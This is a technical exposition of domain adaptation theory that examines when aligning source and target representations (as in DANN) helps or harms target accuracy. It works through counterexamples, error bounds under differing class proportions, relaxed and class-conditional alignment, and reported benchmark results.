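Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0) and have label 1 when x > −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2) and have label 1 when x < 3/2. The rule "predict 1 when −1/2 < x < 3/2" makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0 before encoding for any class that contains this rule.

The encoder shifts both intervals onto (0, 1):

g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0,  and  g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

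The representation Z is now uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, so every divergence between the marginals is zero. The source threshold of −1/2 and the target threshold of 3/2 both map to 1/2, but source examples have label 1 when z > 1/2, while target examples have label 1 when z < 1/2. For instance, the source input −0.25, which has label 1, and the target input 1.75, which has label 0, both map to 0.75.

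Whatever a classifier predicts at a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since z has the same density in both domains, it follows that

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1 for every classifier h.

The encoder has thus raised λ from 0 to 1. The classifier "predict 1 when z > 1/2" has no source error but is always wrong in the target, and any change that lowers the source error raises the target error by the same amount. The classic bound still holds, with ε_T ≤ 0 + 0 + 1, but the only nonzero term is λ, which the training objective leaves out. Half the labels are positive in each domain, so unequal class proportions did not cause the failure. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound on the joint error depends on a difference in class proportions, so it is zero.

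A different encoder would have worked perfectly. Instead of shifting the target interval, one can fold the line at x = 1/2:

g′(x) = 3/2 − |x − 1/2|.

This also makes Z uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, but now label 1 means z > 1/2 in both. The shift and the fold both have zero source error and zero divergence, but their target errors are 1 and 0 respectively. If the target labels were reversed, the target errors would swap, but the labelled source data and unlabelled target data would stay the same, so more data of either kind would not help a learner choose between the shift and the fold.

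### A bound that includes the disagreement between labels

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a term that makes this failure easier to see. Suppose that the representation determines the label in each domain, and let f_S(z) and f_T(z) be the correct labels for z in the source and the target. With the same divergence d(S, T) as in the classic bound, their result for binary classifiers is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + min { P_S(f_S ≠ f_T), P_T(f_S ≠ f_T) }.

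The last term is the share of examples on which the two labelling functions disagree, measured in whichever domain makes it smaller.

The proof of the version with P_T uses the fact that if h gets a target example wrong, either h disagrees with f_S there or f_S disagrees with f_T. The rates at which h and f_S disagree in the target and in the source differ by at most ½ d(S, T), and the source rate is ε_S(h). To prove the version with P_S, we compare h with f_T instead and apply the triangle inequality in the source.

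Both arguments need the labelling functions to belong to the class H over which the divergence takes its maximum. The published theorem omits this condition and fails without it. For example, if H contains only the classifier that always predicts 0, and both domains share a labelling function that assigns 0 to every source input and 1 to every target input, then the source error, the divergence and the disagreement term are all zero, but the target error is 1. Adding the labelling functions to H repairs the theorem, as does replacing the divergence with total variation.

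For the shifted intervals, f_S and f_T disagree at every z, so the bound equals the true target error of 1. Before encoding, the disagreement term is harder to interpret because source data do not determine f_S on (1, 2) and target data do not determine f_T on (−1, 0). Extending Zhao and colleagues' two threshold rules over the whole line makes the term 1/2, while using the perfect rule for both domains makes it 0.

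Zhao and colleagues note that the term vanishes under covariate shift, so matched marginals and a low source error would then be sufficient. This is true if P(Y|Z) is the same in both domains, but covariate shift in the inputs does not ensure that. The shifted intervals satisfy covariate shift before encoding, since one rule labels both domains correctly.

### Lost information and missing overlap

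Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain how the encoder can increase λ, the optimal joint error. Fixing an encoder restricts the class of all allowed encoder-classifier combinations to those that use that encoder. This restriction cannot increase the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of models, and cannot decrease λ, which is a minimum over models. An encoder may therefore reduce the measured divergence while increasing the unmeasured λ.

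Their example shows that this failure can occur even with a simple encoder. Inputs lie in a square centred on zero and have label 1 when the vertical coordinate is positive. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target fills the other two. The encoder must keep exactly one coordinate, and the classifier can only apply a threshold to it. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. Keeping the vertical coordinate gives a target error of 0, but keeping the horizontal one gives a target error of 1, because inputs with label 1 are on the left in the source and on the right in the target. Covariate shift holds and one of the two allowed encoders is ideal, but the training data give no reason to prefer it.

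In both examples the source and target inputs do not overlap. With overlap, source labels do contain evidence about target inputs, and the marginals need not match. Johansson and colleagues therefore derive a bound that penalizes missing overlap instead of differences in density. Let p_S(z) and p_T(z) be the densities of the representation and τ a small positive threshold. For classification error, the bound is

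ε_T(h) ≤ E_S[w(Z) · 1{h(Z) ≠ Y}] + G + η.

It has three parts:

- The first is a weighted source error. The weight w(z) is p_T(z)/p_S(z) where the source density is at least τ, and 1 elsewhere.
- G is the amount by which target probability exceeds source probability in places where the source density is below τ.
- η is the change in error from replacing the source's label probabilities P_S(Y|z) with the target's P_T(Y|z), averaged over target representations.

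The proof writes the target error as an average over target representations, then replaces P_T(Y|z) with P_S(Y|z), which adds η to the bound. Where the source density is at least τ, reweighting source examples reproduces the target average exactly. Where it is lower, source examples get weight 1, and the target probability in excess of the source probability adds at most G, since no error rate exceeds 1.

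We can estimate G from unlabelled data and the weighted error by adding source labels, but estimating η requires target labels. For the shifted intervals and the classifier with no source error, the weighted error and G are both 0 and η is 1. If the domains are identical, the bound equals the source error, so it does not overshoot as the classic bound does.

A measure that penalizes missing overlap can also rank two problems in the opposite order from MMD. Johansson and colleagues plot one pair of densities in which the source covers the whole target and another in which it leaves part of the target uncovered. MMD is smaller for the second pair, although only the first supports reliable transfer. With a threshold of 0.2, G is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

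An invertible encoder loses no information, so under covariate shift η is zero. But if the source and target inputs do not overlap, an invertible encoder cannot make their representations overlap. To create overlap, an encoder has to map some source and target inputs to the same point, and we cannot tell from the unlabelled data whether those inputs share a label. Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the encoder close to invertible by adding a reconstruction loss, which penalizes representations from which a decoder cannot recover the input.

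Adding a reconstruction loss would not help with the shifted intervals. Under both the shift and the fold, each z comes from one source input and one target input, and the best decoder outputs their midpoint. Its mean squared error is 1 for the shift and about 1.08 for the fold, so the loss is slightly lower for the shift, which reverses the labels.

### When encoding cannot increase the mismatch in P(Y|Z)

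Nguyen and colleagues recognize that aligning P(Z) might increase the mismatch in P(Y|Z), perhaps without limit. Their Proposition 2 gives conditions under which this cannot happen:

E_T KL[P_T(Y|Z) ‖ P_S(Y|Z)] ≤ E_T KL[P_T(Y|X) ‖ P_S(Y|X)].

The main conditions are that the representation keeps all information about the label in the source, I_S(Z; Y) = I_S(X; Y), and that the ratio P_T(x, y)/P_S(x, y) never exceeds some finite number N. The bounded ratio implies overlap. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that averaging P_S(Y|z) over the encoder's random outputs for x gives P_S(Y|x). For a deterministic encoder, this follows from keeping all the label information. The proof for that case has four steps:

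1. The label information lost in the source, I_S(X; Y) − I_S(Z; Y), is the average of KL[P_S(Y|x) ‖ P_S(Y|g(x))] over source inputs. Since none is lost, P_S(Y|x) = P_S(Y|g(x)) for all source inputs, except perhaps a set of probability zero.
2. Overlap gives that set probability zero in the target as well, so the equality also holds for target inputs.
3. Fix a representation z. P_T(Y|z) is the average of P_T(Y|x) over the target inputs that map to z, and P_S(Y|x) is the same for all of them. KL divergence is convex in its first argument, which means that the divergence of an average is at most the average divergence. Hence KL[P_T(Y|z) ‖ P_S(Y|z)] is at most the average of KL[P_T(Y|x) ‖ P_S(Y|x)] over those inputs.
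4. Averaging over target representations gives the result.

Nguyen and colleagues derive the last two steps differently, using the fact that encoding the input cannot increase the information about the label in the target domain.

The shifted intervals satisfy the condition on information, because the encoder is one-to-one on the source. They violate overlap, because no target input occurs in the source, so step 2 fails. The mismatch in P(Y|Z) is infinite because, at every z, the target's label has probability zero in the source. Adding random noise to the encoder can make the representations overlap, but it would not restore the guarantee, which requires the inputs to overlap.

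Even when the inputs do overlap, a small loss of label information in the source can do great damage in the target. Consider four inputs whose labels are the same in both domains:

| Input | Label | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 49.9% | 0% |
| b | 1 | 49.9% | 0% |
| c | 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| d | 0 | 0.1% | 50% |

An encoder that merges a with c, and b with d, makes the marginals identical. The best source classifier then predicts 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Its source error is only 0.2%, but it is wrong on every target example. Merging a with d, and b with c, gives no error in either domain. Overlap lets source labels distinguish the two encoders, but their source errors differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and a sample of 100 labelled source examples has an 82% chance of containing neither c nor d. The probability ratio here is N = 500. Proposition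 2 allows any finite N because it assumes the information loss is exactly zero.

In image benchmarks, the source and target domains often do not overlap. Johansson and colleagues point out that the colour images in MNIST-M, which place handwritten digits over photographs, never occur in the black-and-white MNIST dataset. VisDA17's real images also never occur among its renderings, so Proposition 2 cannot explain why KL-guided adaptation did well on that benchmark.

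### What alignment adds when its guarantee applies

Under the conditions of Proposition 2, a classifier that learns the source probabilities perfectly does not need alignment. It outputs P_S(Y|Z), which equals P_S(Y|X) on target inputs by steps 1 and 2 of the proof. Every encoder that meets the conditions therefore gives the same predictions and the same target loss, whether or not it aligns the marginals. Minimizing KL[P_T(Z) ‖ P_S(Z)] lowers Nguyen and colleagues' bound on this loss without changing the loss itself.

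If covariate shift also holds exactly, P_S(Y|X) equals P_T(Y|X), and the classifier trained on the source is already the best possible one for the target. Alignment could still help with finite data or a restricted model. In the example with four inputs, the source has very few labelled examples of c and d, and an encoder that merges them with the right common inputs would need fewer. The standard alternative, *importance weighting*, multiplies the loss on each source example by P_T(x)/P_S(x). This estimates the target error without bias, but c and d would each have a weight of 500, so the estimate would depend on a few examples.

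Experiments with overlapping domains show that alignment can reduce performance on the target. Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as both source and target, then removed more and more digit classes from the target. DANN's performance got steadily worse, even though the source had labelled examples of every remaining digit. When they kept DANN's encoder and retrained only the classifier with target labels, it did almost as well as a model trained entirely on labelled target data. The features still separated the digits, but the classifier trained on the source no longer matched them.

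In *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021) kept all ten digits in the target but varied their shares from 5% to 20%. Training on the source alone gave 99% target accuracy, while DANN gave 67%. Associative domain adaptation, which aligns the domains less strictly by relying on clusters in the data, gave 97%.

### Why the methods often work anyway

Marginal alignment has nevertheless produced large gains on benchmarks without overlap. For MNIST to MNIST-M, Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results of over 55% accuracy with source data alone and over 80% with unlabelled target data added. A likely explanation is that the encoders reach some aligned solutions more easily than others. This is an example of *inductive bias*, which is anything in a model or its training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For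 the shifted intervals, a bias towards the fold would be enough for alignment to succeed.

Limiting the encoder's complexity is one source of bias. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2019) gives an example in the plane where a flexible encoder reaches zero source error and zero divergence but misclassifies the whole target domain. The best linear encoders leave a small divergence because the class proportions differ slightly between domains, but they keep the labels matched and allow perfect target predictions.

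Their bound adds a penalty for the range of available encoders. It is the largest change, between source and target, in how often two encoders lead the same classifier to different predictions:

C = max |P_S(h(g(X)) ≠ h(g′(X))) − P_T(h(g(X)) ≠ h(g′(X)))|, over h, g and g′.

If the encoder class contains both the shift and the fold, C is 1, because with the classifier "predict 1 when z > 1/2" the two encoders always agree in the source and never agree in the target. Unlike λ, C depends only on the inputs, not on target labels. The bound still contains a version of the joint error, now minimized over encoders as well as classifiers, plus twice the source error with the current encoder. Excluding the shift from the class could reduce C, though a class that is too small may be unable to align the domains.

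Chuang and colleagues tested this trade-off with DANN on Amazon reviews, using book reviews as the source and kitchen product reviews as the target. They kept a four-layer classifier and varied the depth of the encoder. As they added encoder layers, target error first fell and then rose. In an eight-layer network, target error also depended on which layer they aligned, and was lowest at an intermediate one. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) describes the same trade-off.

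However, a simple encoder is not necessarily safe. The only two encoders in Johansson and colleagues' square are both linear, and one of them reverses the labels. The encoder has to suit the shift. Siry and colleagues changed one design choice at a time to see which ones mattered. Their digit datasets include SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives target accuracy with source training alone and with DANN.

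| Source and target | Design choice | Source only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to inverted colours | No batch normalization | 5% | 4% |
| MNIST to inverted colours | Batch normalization | 50% | 95% |
| MNIST to moved, scaled and rotated digits | No average pooling | 51% | 48% |
| MNIST to moved, scaled and rotated digits | Average pooling | 80% | 95% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | Random starting weights | 17% | 63% |
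| MNIST to MNIST-M | Pretrained on ImageNet | 60% | 99% |
| SVHN to MNIST | Random starting weights | 65% | 71% |
| SVHN to MNIST | Pretrained on ImageNet | 83% | 88% |
| MNIST to SVHN | Random starting weights | 7% | 10% |
| MNIST to SVHN | Pretrained on ImageNet | 25% | 15% |

Batch normalization rescales a network's activations, and average pooling discards the position of features in the image. Each makes the encoder less sensitive to some changes that don't alter the digit. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gives the encoder general visual features.

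In most of these tests, DANN worked well where the source-trained features already transferred reasonably well, possibly because adversarial training moves target examples towards nearby source examples. If most target sevens already lie closest to the source sevens, alignment can bring in the rest, but it can make the error worse if most lie closest to the source ones. MNIST to MNIST-M with random starting weights is a partial exception, since accuracy rose from 17% to 63%. These results have no error bars, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

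Siry and colleagues checked the starting features more directly by giving each target example the majority label of its 50 nearest source examples in the feature space. For SVHN to MNIST, this label was correct 25% of the time with frozen ImageNet features, 56% after source training from random weights, and 84% after pretraining followed by source training. The useful bias therefore came from both the pretrained weights and the way source training changed them. On Office-31, a dataset of photographs of office objects, the pretrained features were already good, and DANN lowered accuracy on three of the four transfers tested.

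The success of alignment also depends on the direction of transfer. SVHN's digits vary in font, scale and colour, so features learned from them also work on the plainer MNIST digits. In the reverse direction, the learned features do not carry over, and alignment mixed up the classes. Siry and colleagues note that papers often report SVHN to MNIST but not the reverse, which makes alignment look more dependable than it is. Randomly changing the colours of the MNIST digits and their backgrounds raised DANN's accuracy on SVHN from 15% to 60%.

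A bias that usually helps can also hurt. In another test, Siry and colleagues greyed out one of ten pixels in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image (a small photograph of an animal or vehicle) and used the pixel's position as the label. In the source, the position always matched the object in the photograph, but in the target the two were unrelated. A randomly initialized network learned to use the pixel, reaching 95% target accuracy without alignment and 99% with DANN. A pretrained network did worse because its initial features made the object easy to recognize and filtered out details as small as one pixel.

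## The cost of matching marginals when class proportions differ

When class proportions differ between domains, no encoder can align the marginals perfectly and also allow a classifier with no errors in either domain. If P(Z) is the same in both domains, so is the distribution of the prediction h(Z). The classifier therefore predicts each class at the same rate in both domains, but the true rates differ, so some predictions must be wrong. In the shifted-intervals example, the class proportions were the same in both domains, and a different encoder, the fold, would have avoided the failure.

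### Counting the errors

Suppose that half the examples are positive in the source and 90% are positive in the target, and that an encoder has aligned the marginals perfectly. Let p be the share of examples that the classifier labels positive, which is now the same in both domains. In the source,

p − 0.5 = P_S(h(Z) = 1, Y = 0) − P_S(h(Z) = 0, Y = 1),

because false positives raise the predicted share above the true one and false negatives lower it. The two probabilities on the right add up to the source error, so their difference cannot exceed it: |p − 0.5| ≤ ε_S. In the same way, |p − 0.9| ≤ ε_T. Whatever p is, its distances from 0.5 and 0.9 sum to at least 0.4, so

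ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_S − π_T| = 0.40,

where π_S and π_T are the shares of positives. At least one domain therefore has an error of 0.2 or more. If the classifier makes no source errors, its target error is at least 0.4. It reaches this minimum when the encoder maps 40% of the target examples, all of them positive, to places where the source has negatives. Four out of five negative predictions in the target are then wrong.

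The argument uses only the predictions, so a larger encoder, more data or a separate encoder for each domain would not lower the bound. It also works for more than two classes. Each error moves one example from its true class to another, so the error rates on the two domains must sum to at least the total variation between their class proportions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

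If the marginals match only approximately, the share of positive predictions can differ between domains by at most the total variation between P_S(Z) and P_T(Z), which we can call V. The bound then becomes

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_S − π_T| − V.

If a classifier makes no errors in either domain, V must be at least 0.4. With equally many examples from each domain, the best domain classifier is then right at least 70% of the time. Guessing "target" for every positive prediction and "source" for every negative one is enough to reach 70%.

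*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the exact version for algorithmic fairness. If a classifier gives positive predictions to two demographic groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference between the proportions of each group whose true label is positive. The paper also shows that this bound can be reached. If everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative, a classifier that always predicts the same label has an error rate of 0 in one group and 1 in the other.

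*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) proves the case with no source error and tests it with the proportions used here. Each class was a cloud of points in the plane, and its position and shape changed between domains. DANN's accuracy was above 99% with a balanced target but fell to 59.1% when 90% of the target was in one class, close to the 60% ceiling for a classifier with no source errors. Training on the source alone gave 89.4%. Since only the target's class proportions had changed, this is strong evidence that they caused DANN's failure.

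### The Jensen-Shannon bound

Zhao and colleagues derive another lower bound, based on the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL[P ‖ M] + ½ KL[Q ‖ M].

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 when logarithms are to base 2. If both domains are equally likely, the divergence between their representation distributions equals I(D; Z), the mutual information between the domain D and the representation Z, which an ideal DANN discriminator would measure.

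The square root of the divergence is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Let d_Y be this distance between the source and target class proportions, and d_Z the distance between P_S(Z) and P_T(Z). The derivation has four steps:

1. **Data processing.** The prediction is a function of Z, so it cannot reveal more about the domain than Z does. The distance between the two domains' predicted class proportions is therefore at most d_Z.
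2. **Triangle inequality.** One can go from the true source proportions to the predicted source proportions, then to the predicted target proportions, and finally to the true target proportions. The direct distance d_Y is at most the sum of these three distances.
3. **Link to error.** Within a domain, the divergence between true and predicted proportions is at most their total variation, which is at most the error rate. The corresponding distances are therefore at most √ε_S and √ε_T.
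4. **Combination.** Together, these steps give d_Y ≤ d_Z + √ε_S + √ε_T. The sum of the two square roots is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)).

Rearranging and squaring gives, whenever d_Y ≥ d_Z,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

In the example, the average class proportions are 30% negative and 70% positive. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target proportions is about 0.147, so d_Y is about 0.383. With perfect alignment, d_Z is zero and the bound is 0.147/2, or about 0.07. The bound is valid but loose, since the errors sum to at least 0.40 by direct counting.

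Most of the slack comes from step 3. If the classifier makes no source errors, half of its target predictions are positive, while 90% of the true target labels are. The total variation between these proportions is 0.4, but their Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.147. Step 4 then halves the result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend the bound to any number of classes. Step 3 still works because the total variation between true and predicted proportions never exceeds the error rate. They also extend the bound to discriminators that receive the prediction together with the representation. The main example is the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), which multiplies the representation by each class's predicted probability and passes the products to the discriminator as one vector, with one block per class.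 If the classifier predicts a single class with certainty, only that class's block is nonzero.

If the classifier is perfect and the class proportions match, fooling CDAN's discriminator aligns Z within each class. But step 1 still applies, with d_Z now measured on the combined features, because the position of their nonzero block reveals the prediction. If the combined features match perfectly, the predicted class proportions match too, so different true proportions again force errors. The same reasoning covers alignment at any layer from which the network can compute its prediction.

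### DANN's accuracy during training

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a smaller collection of handwritten digits. They converted all images to 16-by-16-pixel greyscale and used the same small convolutional network throughout. Target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The researchers attribute the decline to training the encoder and discriminator for too long when the class proportions differ.

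The curves show that rising source accuracy is not a safe guide to when to stop training. They are weaker evidence that differing class proportions caused the decline in target accuracy, because the experiment had no comparison run with equal proportions, and an encoder that gradually merges the wrong classes could produce the same decline even if the proportions were equal. A lower bound on target error also does not predict how that error will change during training, because the actual error may be far above the bound.

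For MNIST and USPS, the Jensen-Shannon bound is too small to explain much. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report a divergence of less than 0.01 between the datasets' class proportions, so even with perfect alignment, the lower bound on the combined error is less than half a percentage point. The counting bound could be larger, but at this divergence it is at most about 12 points.

Experiments that deliberately change the class proportions are more informative. Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept all of USPS as the target. DANN's accuracy again declined during training, and it declined more than with the original proportions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 transfer tasks from MNIST to USPS by randomly subsampling classes in one domain. DANN's accuracy fell sharply as the difference between the domains' class proportions grew.

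On several benchmarks, they also kept only 30% of the source examples in the first half of the classes. Office-Home, which has the most classes of these benchmarks, contains 65 kinds of objects in four visual styles. The table gives average target accuracy before and after this change.

| Benchmark | Source only, original | Source only, thinned | DANN, original | DANN, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
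| MNIST and USPS | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| VisDA17 | 48.4% | 49.0% | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| Office-31 | 77.8% | 75.7% | 82.7% | 76.2% |
| Office-Home | 56.4% | 51.3% | 59.6% | 51.8% |

Thinning also leaves less training data, but this affects the source-only models too. DANN's advantage over them halved on the digits and almost disappeared on the two office datasets. These figures probably understate the damage because they use the best test accuracy reached during training, which nobody could identify without target labels.

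The errors on individual digits fit the counting argument. The source was USPS with digits 0 to 4 thinned, so these digits were more common in the target. The network recognized 97% of the target fours without adaptation but 78% with DANN, which labelled another 18% as nines. DANN also labelled 26% of threes as fives, but the network without adaptation already did so for 20% of them, so alignment explains only part of that confusion. Overall accuracy still rose from 74% to 87%, largely because DANN recognized 92% of the nines, up from 18%.

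DANN probably had not matched the marginals exactly in this run. Digits are about equally common in MNIST, so the reported class weights imply a total variation distance of about 0.21 between the source and target class proportions. If the marginals matched exactly, the source and target errors would sum to at least that much. DANN's target error was 0.13, so either its source error was at least 0.08 or the marginals still differed. Stopping before the marginals match can therefore give better target accuracy than continuing until they do.

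### Relaxing the requirement

Matching does not have to be exact, and reverse KL is already a looser form of it. *Asymmetrically relaxed alignment*, which Wu, Winston and colleagues propose, stops penalizing the encoder altogether once the density ratio is small enough:

p_T(z) ≤ (1 + β) p_S(z) for every z.

Setting β = 0 requires the source and target distributions to be equal. With a larger β, the target density at each point can be anywhere from zero to 1 + β times the source density, so the target still has no examples where the source has none.

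A classifier can then predict a class up to 1 + β times as often in the target as in the source. For zero error in both domains, 1 + β must be at least the largest class weight. In the example, that weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so β must be at least 0.8. With β = 0.5, a classifier with no source errors can label at most 75% of the target positive, so its target error is at least 0.15.

One can train with this condition by replacing DANN's divergence with one that is zero whenever the condition holds. One version uses the discriminator to rank the source examples in each batch by how much they resemble the target, then aligns the target with only the top 1/(1 + β) of them. With β = 1, the alignment loss leaves out half of each source batch. Another remedy, reweighting by class, requires estimates of the class weights.

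The looser condition has a price, which appears in the bound

ε_T ≤ (1 + β) ε_S + η.

As in Johansson and colleagues' bound, η is the change in error due to the mismatch in P(Y|Z). The source error is multiplied by 1 + β because the target may be concentrated where the classifier makes its source errors. With a source error of 2% and β = 4, the first term alone is 10%.

The relaxed condition also does not limit η, because every encoder that aligns the marginals exactly also satisfies it, including the one that reverses the labels of the shifted intervals. Relaxation removes the errors that exact alignment forces when class proportions differ, but an encoder can still match the wrong classes.

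To rule this out, Wu and colleagues add an assumption about the inputs. Suppose the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most L and maps the two source classes to regions at least Δ apart. Suppose also that a chain of target inputs with the same label connects each target input to one in an area the source covers, with every step shorter than Δ/L. Each step then moves the representation by less than Δ. The density condition keeps the chain's representations inside the two regions, so the chain cannot cross from one to the other, and the target input gets the right class.

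They give the example of a source with small and medium-sized cats and dogs and a target with medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized animals connect the large ones to the source. When the assumptions hold only approximately, their bound is

ε_T ≤ (1 + β) ε_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of the target that violates the density condition, δ₂ is the share of the source outside the two separated regions, and δ₃ is the share of the target without a suitable chain. Estimating δ₃ would require target labels. If the source and target inputs do not overlap, as with the shifted intervals, no chain reaches the source and the bound is useless.

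On the synthetic data with 90% of the target in one class, all five relaxed versions exceeded 99% accuracy with β = 4. With β = 0.5, two of them still reached 97.6% and 99.9%. Training evidently did not enforce the condition exactly, because exact enforcement would have limited a classifier with no source errors to 85%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on MNIST and USPS, with a balanced source and a target containing either all ten digits or only five. With five, each digit is twice as common in the target as in the source, so β must be at least 1. The last column gives the range across six relaxed versions, with β set to 1, 2 or 4.

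| Transfer | Target digits | Source only | DANN | Relaxed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6–81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 48.7–67.5% |
| MNIST to USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3–82.0% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0 to 4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 68.2–86.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5 to 9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 34.7–45.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 58.5–78.8% |

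Relaxation usually helped a lot when half the digits were missing, but some versions still did worse than training on the source alone. With all ten digits, every relaxed version did worse than DANN on the transfer from USPS to MNIST. The right β depends on the target's class proportions, which are unknown without further assumptions. Wu and colleagues found no clear relationship between β and accuracy once β was large enough. They suggest using a moderate value such as 2 or 4, or estimating β from prior knowledge of the target.

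## What matching the class-conditional distributions guarantees

Class-conditional alignment lets P(Z) change with the class proportions, so it does not force the errors that marginal alignment does. It also rules out the encoder that reversed the labels of the shifted intervals, because that encoder made P(Z|Y=1) completely different in the two domains. It still permits the fold, which matched both P(Z|Y) and P(Z).

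### Error rates carry over class by class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues derive a guarantee from generalized label shift, the assumption that P(Z|Y=y) is the same in both domains for every class y. Since the prediction h(Z) depends only on Z, its distribution within each class must also be the same:

P_S(h(Z)=y′|Y=y) = P_T(h(Z)=y′|Y=y).

The rate of each type of confusion is therefore the same in both domains, and so is the total error rate on each class, e_y = P(h(Z) ≠ y|Y=y). A classifier that misses 5% of diseased eyes in the source also misses 5% in the target, however common the disease is there. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) links this property to fairness. When the domains are demographic groups, each group has the same false positive and false negative rates.

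The overall error in a domain is the average of the e_y, weighted by the class proportions. Adding the two domains gives

ε_S + ε_T = Σ e_y [P_S(Y=y) + P_T(Y=y)] ≤ 2 max e_y,

because the proportions sum to 1 in each domain. The same reasoning shows that the target error alone is at most max e_y, whatever the target's class proportions. Source labels are enough to estimate max e_y, unlike λ in the classic bound, but checking the assumption itself still requires target labels.

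A constant encoder trivially satisfies the assumption, but the bound, though true, is then useless because a constant prediction is wrong on every example of all classes but one, which makes 2 max e_y equal to 2. If one fixed rule gives the correct label in both domains, the encoder can output that label, Z = Y. This far better representation also satisfies the assumption, since Z has the same distribution within each class in both domains. Marginal alignment would exclude it whenever the class proportions differ between domains.

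### When the match is only approximate

For imperfect alignment, Tachet des Combes and colleagues define the *conditional error gap*, the largest change between domains in the rate of any one type of confusion:

Δ = max |P_S(h(Z)=y′|Y=y) − P_T(h(Z)=y′|Y=y)|, over all y ≠ y′.

With k classes and e_y now measured in the source, they prove that

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ max e_y × Σ |P_S(Y=y) − P_T(Y=y)| + 2(k − 1)Δ.

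To see why, let e′_y be the error rate on class y in the target. The difference between the errors splits into two sums:

ε_T − ε_S = Σ [P_T(Y=y) − P_S(Y=y)] e_y + Σ P_T(Y=y) (e′_y − e_y).

The change in class proportions bounds the first sum. In the second sum, each class has k − 1 possible wrong predictions, and the rate of each changes by at most Δ, so the sum is at most (k − 1)Δ. This argument is shorter than the published one and halves the last term of the bound. For the shifted intervals, it gives a bound of 1, the true target error, while the published version gives 2.

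Estimating Δ requires target labels, but aligning P(Z|Y) keeps Δ small. This is because Δ cannot exceed the largest total variation between P_S(Z|Y=y) and P_T(Z|Y=y) over the classes y. The error bound weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, a Δ of 0.01 makes the last term 1.28.

In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) derive a bound without the factor k − 1. If the loss never exceeds M, the average loss changes by at most 2M times the sum of two total variation distances, one between the class proportions and the other, averaged over classes, between the class-conditional distributions of Z. The drawback is that total variation counts every difference in Z, including those that the classifier ignores.

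### The best decision rule can change

The best classifier for the source may not be the best for the target, even when class-conditional alignment is perfect. Suppose a binary feature Z equals 1 for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both domains, and the share of positives rises from 50% in the source to 90% in the target.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(Y=1 given Z=1) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
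| P(Y=1 given Z=0) | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of "predict Z" | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of "always predict 1" | 50% | 90% |

The source classifier, which outputs Z as its predicted label, keeps its 80% accuracy in the target, as guaranteed. Its error rate is 0.2 on each class, so its source and target errors sum to exactly 2 max e_y = 0.4. But always predicting 1 would be 90% accurate in the target.

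By Bayes' rule, observing Z = 0 divides the odds of a positive label by 4. In the source, the odds fall from 1 to 1/4, so 0 is the better prediction. In the target, they fall from 9 to 2.25, so even examples with Z = 0 are probably positive. The best prediction for Z = 0 switches from 0 to 1 once positives make up more than 80% of the domain.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the classifier. Always predicting 1 gets every negative example wrong, so it would be useless for screening. If both classes count equally, "predict Z" is still the better rule, with an average per-class accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for always predicting 1.

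Luo and Ren analyse more generally why invariant representations are insufficient when class proportions differ between domains. An encoder cannot change P(Y), so it cannot make the joint distribution P(Z, Y) match across domains. If the classes overlap in Z, as they do here, every classifier makes some errors in both domains, and its error can differ between them. With class-conditional alignment, one classifier can still be perfect in both domains if the classes do not overlap, because Z then determines the label whatever the class proportions.

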